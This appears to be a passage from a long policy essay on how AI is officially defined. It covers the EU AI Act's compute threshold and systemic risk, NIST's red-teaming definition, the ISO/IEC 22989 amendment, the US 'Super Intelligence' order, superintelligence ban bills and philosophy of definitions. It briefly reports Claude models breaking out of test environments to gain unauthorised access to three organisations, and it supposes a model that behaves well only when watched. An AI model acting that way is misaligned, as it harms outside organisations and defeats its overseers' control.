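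*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing threshold rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that regulators have no independent technical way to verify them. A developer might also avoid a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning, or splitting a training run across reporting boundaries. The EU's rules partly address splitting, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute, but the Commission still has to learn about every part of the run.

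Reinforcement learning has made it harder to compare models by their training compute. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and the training process adjusts its parameters according to each attempt's score. The EU's total includes the computation that updates the parameters, so it covers at least part of reinforcement learning. But the total counts every operation equally, and an operation at this stage may improve a model's abilities by a different amount from one in the earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text.

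GPT-5 is the best-known example of a mismatch between training compute and capability. In September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the earlier and generally weaker model. Ranking the two by training compute would therefore put them in the wrong order. This is good evidence against using compute to rank leading models, but much weaker evidence against a threshold, which only has to separate the leading models from the rest. Two models can be ranked in the wrong order and still fall on the same side of the threshold.

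The training-compute threshold also leaves out the computation a model performs when it is used. A model can often solve harder problems by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or making several attempts. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens before answering one question and 100,000 before answering another, it performs a hundred times as much computation on the second question, but its training total is the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use. It notes that even the most technically detailed defence of the EU's threshold covers only training.

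There is no easy fix, since the provider of a downloadable model can't know how much computation other people will use to run it. It may be better to test the model with as much computation as its users could afford. This is close to the existing provision in the Code of Practice that providers match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers. However, it helps only with models already classified as posing systemic risk. If a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations became very capable with long reasoning, the Commission would have to notice it.

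### A weak model that everybody uses

The definition may not cover widespread harm from ordinary models. For example, an old language model that 30,000 employers use to sort job applications might consistently give lower marks to people with foreign-sounding names, so that thousands of qualified applicants never get an interview. The harm would be large and would reach employers through products built on the model. But many other models, weak and strong, make the same mistake, so the risk may not be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires.

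Hacker and colleagues consider what "specific" could mean. If a type of risk, such as discrimination, must be unique to the most advanced models, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, though less effectively. If the most advanced models only need to have the relevant ability, even when other models share it, then writing text would count as a high-impact capability and the hiring model's discrimination could be a systemic risk.

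They conclude, with some regret, that the Act compares levels of risk, so that a risk is systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Help with making a biological weapon would count if the most advanced models gave an attacker much more help than other models do. The hiring model's bias would not, since the most advanced models are about as likely to discriminate as the others. This interpretation fits *Recital 110*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. But the recital also mentions the model's reach, and its examples of systemic risk include "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", which less advanced models can also produce.

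If systemic risk is judged by comparing levels of risk, a risk can stop being systemic even as the danger to the public grows. Suppose only the leading model can help somebody make a virus more infectious. That is a systemic risk. If a dozen cheap models can do it equally well a year later, the leading model no longer adds much, and the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models. The Commission would probably resist this conclusion and could say that the leading models' other abilities still make the risk worse, but the wording makes that harder to argue.

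The Commission might still be able to designate the hiring model as a model with systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) covers a model with an equivalent impact, even if its capabilities are not equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, and Recital 111 mentions several of them, including the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, and the tools that the model can use. Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. With 30,000 employers, the hiring model would meet this threshold if it is general-purpose and the employers are registered users.

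The recital also supports this route, because it lists "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But designation may achieve less than it seems to, because the extra duties in Article 55 concern assessing and reducing systemic risks, which Article 3(65) still ties to high-impact capabilities. The hiring model's provider could argue that the model is now in the class but has no systemic risks to assess. A court might reject that argument, since it would make designation for equivalent impact pointless, but Parliament and the member states could have avoided the problem by defining systemic risk more broadly. Hacker and colleagues make the related criticism that Annex XIII's wider criteria remain tied to a definition about the most advanced models.

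The Code of Practice would not help the job applicants much either. It lists four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider broader types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination could still come up, but Hacker and colleagues doubt whether providers or regulators will pay it much attention.

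*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model with unusual abilities, because of properties other than compute, such as its specific kind of input and output. ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. A route around the compute threshold is useful because a specialised model may matter for what it produces, even if it used too little compute to reach it.

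Under the Act, the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The paper lists the threshold alongside the two conditions in Article 51(1), which could suggest that it is a third way for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. ESM3 must also be a general-purpose model before the Commission can designate it. This may be harder to show, since the Commission's guidelines single out models that generate language, images or video.

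### Systemic risk in finance

In banking, systemic risk comes mainly from the connections between banks. If a small bank fails and can't repay five others, two of those might fail as a result. Customers of the remaining banks might then panic and withdraw their money, putting even a healthy bank in trouble. The first bank needn't be large or sophisticated for this to happen. Hacker and colleagues quote Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk, which refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". EU financial law likewise defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system, with potentially serious consequences for the market and the wider economy.

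The AI Act keeps part of this idea by requiring that a systemic risk be able to spread along the value chain. This covers spread from one model down into products, but not the risks that arise when several models interact or when many organisations rely on models that make the same mistakes.

Suppose 40 banks use three modest models to decide when to sell bonds. Because the models learned from similar data, they all recommend selling on the same morning. Prices fall, and the models respond by recommending more sales. An economist would recognise this as systemic risk, even though none of the models has to match the most advanced ones for it to happen. Testing each model alone might reveal nothing wrong, because each recommendation could be sensible if the other banks weren't selling too.

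Hacker and colleagues look for systemic risk at several levels. A single model can cause it if enough organisations depend on that model, and similar models can cause it by failing together. Systemic risk can also come from building AI into large online platforms, which spread its outputs, or into institutions such as courts, police forces and banks. They propose judging a risk by its scale, whether it harms society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it can spread unpredictably through connected systems.

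They compare the AI Act unfavourably with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lists categories of systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, but has no overall definition of the term. A platform keeps these duties as long as it has enough users, even if its technology is old.

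The AI Act's approach is reasonably defensible, because a model's provider controls how it trains and tests the model, but not which banks use it or what those banks' other models do. Bank supervisors also impose extra requirements on individual banks, because they need somebody to hold responsible, but they consider a bank's connections when deciding which banks to cover. The AI Act mainly classifies models by their capabilities, and leaves their reach for the Commission to consider when it uses its power of designation.

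Hacker and colleagues suggest defining systemic risk separately from the models covered by Article 55. The Act could recognise that weak models cause systemic risk and still give extra duties only to providers of models above a certain level of compute or capability, for example to spare small companies. This seems right, because the threshold for extra duties would then be an open policy choice and would not imply that risks below it are not systemic.

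### Proposals and pressure to change the threshold

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research arm, published six studies on general-purpose models in October 2025. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists training compute, safety benchmarks, reach and changes in model behaviour among their subjects. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected the findings to inform policy under the Act. Outside researchers wrote the studies, which are not Commission decisions.

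In their study of compute thresholds in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the threshold but updating it regularly, through fixed review periods and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also suggest that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run, and they ask for clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that it will exceed the threshold.

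Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025) offers a framework for measuring and reporting a model's reach, which CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains as the number of people using it. A reach measure would catch the hiring model, which no sensible compute threshold could. Unlike compute, however, reach is unknown before release, when testing could prevent the most harm. It is also hard to count for models that people download and run on their own computers. Using both measures would work better than using either alone.

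Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported on 9 April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He wrote that the threshold was based on 2023 technology and expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, because the definition concerns risks specific to the most advanced models. The figures don't contradict each other, since one provider can release several models, but the drafters' assumption will eventually stop holding as more companies become able to reach the threshold.

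*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The consolidated text of Article 51 shows no changes from that regulation, and the training-compute threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaches on 2 August 2026, so the threshold now has financial consequences. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without another amendment to the Act.

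Whether the threshold should be raised or lowered is less obvious. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years. In that time, a model trained with 10^25 operations would go from being one of the largest to having less than a fiftieth of the largest model's training compute. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) requires, this growth is a good reason to raise it.

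A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of dangerous ability has to fall as more efficient training methods let developers reach that level with less compute. Under Recital 111, the Commission should adjust the threshold for both better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but the recital contains no guidance on what to do when the first is a reason to lower it and the second is a reason to raise it.

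Raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations would remove the presumption for the 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25. That would be correct if the model is no longer among the most advanced. But its capabilities, and what people can do with them, would not have changed. Its provider would no longer have to assess the risks unless the Commission designated the model or otherwise showed that it had high-impact capabilities.

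## How official definitions are copied, revised and renamed

The EU AI Act directs the European Commission to update the Act's compute threshold as the technology changes. Few other official definitions include such an instruction. A definition can stay in use after the policy behind it has ended, or continue to describe AI systems from several years ago. Officials can also attach an unchanged definition to a different word, as the US government did in September 2026.

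### Red-teaming after the order's revocation

Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming because it called for developers of the most powerful models to report to the government how those models performed in red-team tests. NIST copied only the definition's main sentence into its guide SP 800-218A and its online glossary, leaving out the examples of faults and the mention of adversarial methods.

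President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, but NIST still had the definition in its glossary in March 2026. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It also required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the statutory notes on the legal website CounselStack. Reviewers could reasonably have left the definition alone because it doesn't obviously conflict with the new policy, or they may never have looked at it.

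The glossary credits only the guide, so a reader who wants to know why the definition covers tests with no adversary has to trace the guide's wording back to the order and see how much more the order contained.

The survival of the wording is not a fault in itself, since developers already following the guide would have gained nothing from losing a definition halfway through a project. Trump's January order and Biden's order both define "artificial intelligence" by referring to a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which only Congress can change. NIST, however, can change its glossary at any time and has no particular deadline for doing so. After NIST published a much stricter definition of red teaming in its 2025 report AI 700-2, the glossary entry still gave only the older one.

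### The generative-AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 came out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and doesn't define generative AI. The German standards institute, DIN, lists work on ISO/IEC's amendment as starting on 24 May 2024. National bodies voted on the ISO/IEC draft from 25 August to 17 November 2025. A catalogue of European standards gives 17 March 2027 as the planned publication date of the European edition. If the committees keep to that date, the amendment will have taken about 34 months, including 16 after the vote.

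In May 2026, the Serbian standards institute still listed the ISO/IEC amendment at stage 40.60, which means that voting has closed. In June, DIN still listed only the draft from September 2025. According to its cover, the draft is subject to change, so the published definitions may differ from those that national bodies voted on.

A few of the draft's definitions could be improved. The draft defines a token as a unit of content that a model "treats as semantically meaningful". It is far from clear that a model treats the "aw" in "strawberry" as meaningful, but engineers would call it a token if the model received it as a separate chunk. The draft also defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system". Read strictly, this excludes a finished model until someone builds it into a system.

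The draft also includes a claim that could turn out to be false, which is that retrieval-augmented generation "helps to mitigate hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. This may often reduce hallucinations, but the effect presumably depends on the documents and the model. The committee should be wary of including findings that researchers could soon overturn, because amending a vocabulary takes years.

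Several of the draft's 17 new definitions describe techniques that were already familiar when the work began. One covers generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, which train one part of a network to produce samples and another to tell them from real ones. None of the 17 covers reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, about four months after work on the amendment began. The draft's definition of "large language model" is broad enough to include reasoning models but doesn't distinguish them from other language models. That distinction would be useful in a testing standard because a reasoning model's score can depend heavily on how long the tester lets it work.

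The new definitions don't cover agents either. The 2022 standard already defines an "AI agent" as, roughly, an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which includes a robot vacuum cleaner. People now mostly use the term for a language model with software that lets it browse the internet, run programs and take many steps without asking permission. The difference became hard to ignore in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

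The draft defines a generative AI system as one based on techniques and models that "aim to generate new content". Claude fits this definition because the commands it wrote were new text. But the definition omits that software carries out the commands, which is what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot.

A further amendment may fill these gaps. DIN lists ISO/IEC's Amendment 2 as begun on 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting closed on the generative-AI amendment, but does not describe its contents.

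The committee has good reason to work slowly. Other standards and contracts cite ISO/IEC 22989, and a vocabulary that changed with every product launch would be useless to them. But engineers who need a definition of "agent" now will take one from elsewhere, perhaps from a supplier. By the time the committee defines the word, it may have to choose between several meanings that companies already use in their documents.

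### From artificial intelligence to "Super Intelligence"

The US government changed its vocabulary much faster. On 22 September 2026, President Trump announced at the United Nations that US documents would call the technology "super intelligence", and a week later he signed Executive Order 14434. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *What’s In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and contains no penalties.

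The administration has given different reasons for the change. Trump argued at the UN that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as reported by Walker (2026) in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. But "artificial" can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light, and "artificial intelligence" uses the word in much the same way. The order argues more convincingly that the old name understates the abilities of today's frontier systems, which do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, makes the same point.

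Public opinion probably mattered too. Hindustan Times reports that the new name is meant to improve perceptions of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Before the UN speech, Trump asked his social media followers to choose a name. According to Walker, "superior intelligence" won at least one of these social media polls.

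"Superintelligence" already had a meaning. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. Researchers who warn about superintelligence usually mean something like this. Walker reported that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the concept. The summary of Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the new name as "an existing term of art". The order spells it as two words, but the two spellings sound the same in a speech.

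Until Congress or the president decides otherwise, the order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) covers as artificial intelligence, rather than in the older sense. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of human-defined objectives. This includes spam filters but might exclude a superintelligence in the older sense if it had developed objectives that no human gave it.

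The order's main argument is about the most advanced systems, but the name applies to less advanced ones too. On NIST's website, *SI measurement and evaluation* describes the agency's "long history of SI measurement and evaluation activities", starting with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. This is correct under the order's definition, because a program that suggests whose fingerprint the police have found is making a prediction. But Good had published his speculation about ultraintelligent machines only a few years earlier, and a reader who knows the word from him or Bostrom would think NIST was testing machines of that kind.

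The NIST page lists common terminology among the things the agency is working to establish, but it mixes old and new terms. NIST now describes its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI as a "super intelligence (SI)" evaluation programme. "AI" remains in the programme's name and in that of the NIST AI Innovation Lab. The page also still refers to "the new US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", which the government renamed in 2025. Somebody seems to have replaced one term throughout without otherwise updating the text.

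Wiley warns of a wider mismatch if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own policies. For now the mismatch is mostly an inconvenience, because the order ties the new term to an existing definition, so readers can translate. A company bidding for a federal contract may need "SI" in its proposal, "AI" when it cites a statute, and ISO's terms in its technical documentation.

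### Bills to ban superintelligence

The new name was introduced while other politicians were trying to ban superintelligence. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the "forthcoming" Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled the bill on 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until new safety rules are in place, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban.

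The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The press release for the bill's introduction, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

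The early wording could have banned products already on sale, because a chatbot that writes, translates and programs about as well as people do might already match them across a broad range of tasks. The later wording, with "exceeds" and "most domains", is closer to Bostrom's definition. Neither summary specifies which people a system must match or exceed. This matters because a system can exceed the average person at chess and law long before it exceeds a grandmaster and a judge. The table applies the wordings to three cases.

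| Definition | Fingerprint-matching program | Chatbot about as good as people at many tasks | System far better than anyone at nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people define its objectives |
| Bostrom's sense | No | No | Yes |
| Ban bill, early summary | No | Probably | Yes |
| Ban bill, press release on introduction | No | No, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity | Yes |

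There is no direct legal conflict, since a statute can define its own terms and would take precedence over an executive order. If the bill passed, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would presumably keep its statutory name, and its ban would not apply to fingerprint scanners. But the differing definitions can cause confusion when people quote one another. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), dated March, quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They used the word in its older sense, but a reader who applies the definition in Trump's order could think they want to ban spam filters.

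Trump promised at the UN to "only encourage super intelligence", and Casar used this against him, warning that superintelligence could kill countless people "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". Trump may only have meant AI in general. The two men would disagree even without the disputed word, because Trump doesn't want to rein AI in and Casar wants to halt the development of advanced systems. But the new name makes it harder for listeners to tell whether Trump also favours building machines that surpass people.

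*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 and could change the definition again. The bill might not pass even with Democratic majorities, and Trump could veto it.

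### Pressure to use the new name

Some critics object to the government prescribing words at all. In October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to Arnold & Porter. In late November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. *Reason* journalist Billy Binion compared this to the language policing Trump had criticised among progressives. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that others called it a threat to free speech.

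The White House and the SEC gave no immediate details of the plan. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but would probably need a formal rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis, to create a binding requirement. Companies could then challenge the requirement on First Amendment free-speech grounds.

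One of the SEC's statutes lets it define terms and treat a similar term as misleading if it might confuse investors. That power seems poorly suited to this purpose because the new name is more confusing than the old one. If a company that sells invoice-sorting software says it sells "super intelligence", an investor could easily believe it has built a machine more intelligent than any person.

### The proposed federal definition

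The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and include any amendments to other statutes this would require. No proposed wording seems to have become public by 4 December. Arnold & Porter points out that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, so the adviser may have delivered it on time. Only Congress can adopt the definition, and the new majority may have other priorities.

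The adviser's definition must reflect the capabilities that the order attributes to frontier systems, which suggests something much narrower than 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). But if Congress replaced the existing definition with a narrow one, laws that rely on the existing one might stop covering ordinary AI. According to Mondaq, the provisions that a change could affect include the authorisations for NIST's work on AI standards. Under the narrow definition, fingerprint matching would no longer be "Super Intelligence", but unless the president changed the order, agencies would still be instructed not to call it artificial intelligence.

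## Whether a definition can settle a scientific question

Renaming a technology doesn't change what it can do. Fingerprint-matching programs got no better when the US government began to call fingerprint matching "super intelligence". It is reasonable to hope that an official definition of "red-teaming" or "alignment" will settle some arguments among researchers. In other arguments, the definition may make the disagreement harder to see, or change what researchers work on.

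### Disputes that a definition can end

The philosopher Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Everybody agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

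The case for settling disputes by definition runs as follows:

1. Some disputes arise wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.
2. If both sides adopt the same definition, they stop disagreeing about what the word means.
3. A dispute that arose wholly from that disagreement then has nothing to keep it going.
4. A shared definition therefore ends disputes of this kind.

The argument seems sound, but it covers only wholly verbal disputes, and people in a dispute may not know whether theirs is one. Chalmers recommends forbidding the disputed word and checking whether they still disagree, though any remaining disagreement counts only if it was part of the original dispute. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence, so one pair of engineers may be having a verbal dispute while another pair uses the same words to argue about something real.

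Suppose Maria and Tom disagree about a biologist who spent two weeks testing her own employer's chatbot. Maria says this was red-teaming. Tom says it wasn't, because red teams come from outside. They agree about what the biologist did, what access she had and what she found. Chalmers would have them replace the word with "red-teaming-1" for a structured search for flaws by anybody and "red-teaming-2" for such a search by outsiders. The biologist's work was red-teaming-1 but not red-teaming-2. If Maria and Tom accept this and have nothing left to argue about, their dispute was verbal, and either definition would end it.

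Tom might instead believe that employees find fewer faults than outsiders given the same time and access, perhaps because employees know how the product is supposed to work and try only sensible requests. Maria might doubt it. A definition can't settle their disagreement, but a developer could plant 20 faults in a chatbot, give copies to a team of employees and a team of outsiders, and count the faults each team finds.

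This second disagreement isn't quite part of the first. By Chalmers's rough test, one disagreement is part of another if settling it either way would also settle the other. Maria could come to agree that employees find fewer faults and still call the biologist's work red-teaming, though not very good red-teaming. An official definition that required outsiders would therefore settle the argument over the word, but not the more useful question of whether employees find fewer faults.

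One objection is that Maria and Tom could agree on every fact about red-teaming-1 and red-teaming-2 and still disagree about which one is *really* red-teaming. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what they would still be disagreeing about. It might be how security professionals use the word, which a survey could answer, or how people ought to use it, which they could argue about directly. Once they have answered these questions, he thinks, caring about any further truth for its own sake would be a kind of fetish. His reply is convincing for "red-teaming" because the word names a practice that people invented and can change as they like.

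Chalmers accepts that some verbal disputes matter a great deal. If a hospital has paid for a red-teamed chatbot, whether the developer has kept the contract may depend on whether the biologist's test counts as red-teaming. A definition is useful here because it gives the hospital and the developer an answer they can both rely on, and they could choose either answer before signing the contract.

### Whether a model is dangerous

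Suppose Maria now says that a new model is dangerous and Tom says it isn't. If neither can use the word "dangerous", Maria might say that a biology student with the model would be much more likely to make a working pathogen than one with an internet search, and Tom might deny it. If they came to agree about the students, they would agree about the model too, so this disagreement is part of their original dispute and isn't about words. A law could call every model above some level of training compute "dangerous". Maria and Tom would then know whether to call the model dangerous, but they would still disagree about the students.

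Evidence might not end the dispute either. Suppose researchers give students a harmless task that requires the same skills, and 2 in 100 succeed with an internet search, while 3 in 100 succeed with the model. Maria and Tom both accept the result, and Maria still calls the model dangerous. She may only be using a lower threshold for "dangerous", in which case they are again arguing about a word. But they may also disagree about whether the company should release the model.

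Forbidding words would help less with that disagreement. Chalmers notes that his method fails when people have no other words for what they disagree about. If a language's only moral term were "good", people forbidden to use it couldn't state their moral disagreements, but they would still disagree. "Should" may be such a word. A legislature can decide whether the company may release the model, and it can decide well, but the definition in the statute is not evidence that Maria or Tom was right.

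### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Some definitions do more than end a dispute. They replace a somewhat unclear concept with a more exact one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called "explication". According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, he gave four standards for judging the new concept, all of them matters of degree. It should be similar enough to the old one to do the same job, more exact, fruitful for theory, and as simple as the other three standards allow.

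Similarity doesn't require the new concept to cover exactly the same things. In one of Carnap's examples, biologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which included whales, with a technical one that excluded them. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) notes that the everyday concept still works well for fishmongers. It was less useful to biologists, who wanted a concept that supported many true generalisations.

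Carnap's own work on "confirmation" shows how an exact definition can help with a scientific problem. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but they may mean either of two things:

- The evidence makes the hypothesis likely, so that its probability given the evidence, P(H | E), is above some chosen level.
- The evidence makes the hypothesis more likely than it was before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

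Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen, and a worrying test result leads her to raise this to 10%. The test has confirmed the hypothesis in the second sense, because it made the hypothesis more probable, but not in the first sense if the chosen level is 50%. One newspaper could truthfully report that the test had confirmed fears about the model, and another that it had not. Philosophers ran into the same confusion when Carl Hempel showed that several plausible principles about confirmation together implied that every statement confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that some of these principles were plausible only in the first sense and others only in the second. This distinction resolved the paradox, which new data could not have done.

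To apply Carnap's standards to red-teaming, suppose a committee defines it as a search for faults in which the testers choose each attempt based on the system's earlier answers. This is fairly similar to what security teams do. It leaves out fixed lists of prompts, which some official definitions include, much as the biologists' concept of fish left out whales. The definition is also simple, and it is more exact than "structured testing effort" because a log of the attempts would usually show whether the testers adapted.

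A committee can decide how to word a definition, but only research can show whether the definition is useful. Putting adaptive searches in one category would be useful to researchers if the searches turned out to have something in common, for instance if they regularly found faults that fixed lists missed, or if their success rose predictably with the number of attempts. The category would be less useful if human experts and automated prompt generators behaved completely differently.

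Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method of replacing a concept doesn't solve the original problem and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so the original problem may deserve to disappear. His answer works well for the question of what really counts as red-teaming, but much less well when somebody asks whether a model is dangerous and a committee answers a question about training compute. The person who asked was probably worried that the model would help somebody kill people, and that worry doesn't come from vague language.

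Brun distinguishes explication, which aims to advance a theory, from making a concept more exact for purely practical reasons. The compute threshold in EU law is mainly of the practical kind, so its legal success would not show that it meets Carnap's test of fruitfulness.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

Chalmers mentions a reversed version of the verbal dispute, in which people seem to agree only because they understand a word differently. Standards committees may be especially prone to this, since they need a text that every delegation can accept. The argument that a definition can obscure a question goes like this:

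1. People can accept the same sentence while understanding one of its words differently.
2. When they do, their acceptance is poor evidence that they agree about anything else.
3. Other people, and often the parties themselves, take the accepted sentence as a sign that they do agree, and stop asking.
4. A disagreement can therefore continue unnoticed behind an agreed wording.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and somebody has to check it case by case.

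The draft amendment on generative AI, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), includes a sentence that could easily work this way. It describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that the use of a system and its results are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans" and with human-centred objectives. The next sentence describes safety alignment as the part of this work that puts safeguards into the system and its use. The draft would add both sentences to the standard's explanatory text, not to its numbered definitions, so ISO's rule that a definition must be able to replace its term does not strictly apply to them.

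Even so, a reader who doesn't know what it means for an AI system to be aligned will not learn it from a sentence that uses the word "aligned". The sentence describes alignment as concerning use and outcomes and involving human values, but it doesn't specify how the outcomes must relate to those values or whose values they are.

Engineers could all accept ISO's definition and still disagree about which systems are aligned. Suppose a recruitment assistant ranks men above equally qualified women because the employer prefers men. One engineer says the assistant is aligned because its outcomes match the values and expectations of the person who uses it. Another says it isn't, because the applicants are human too. Or suppose a model behaves perfectly when watched, and has always been watched so far. An engineer who cares about outcomes can call it aligned, but one who cares about what the model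 is trying to do may refuse to do so until she knows why it behaves well.

A person's values and expectations can also conflict. Someone who shows a chatbot a bad poem may expect praise but value honesty more. The draft doesn't indicate which should take priority.

None of this shows that the sentence has obscured anything yet. The draft is still unpublished, and any harm would come later, if a supplier wrote "aligned in accordance with ISO/IEC 22989" in a tender and the buyer took this to settle whose values the system follows.

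### Concepts that people never stop arguing about

A committee might reply that nobody could have done better, because people will always disagree about alignment. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some concepts will always be disputed, such as art, democracy and the Christian tradition. He thought these disputes were genuine, with respectable arguments on both sides, but that no argument would settle them.

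He explained the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, in which the champions are whoever plays best, but there are no points or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and a third for spin. Each team's supporters insist that their team are the true champions and try to win over everybody else. They know that others disagree, so they use the word "champions" "both aggressively and defensively".

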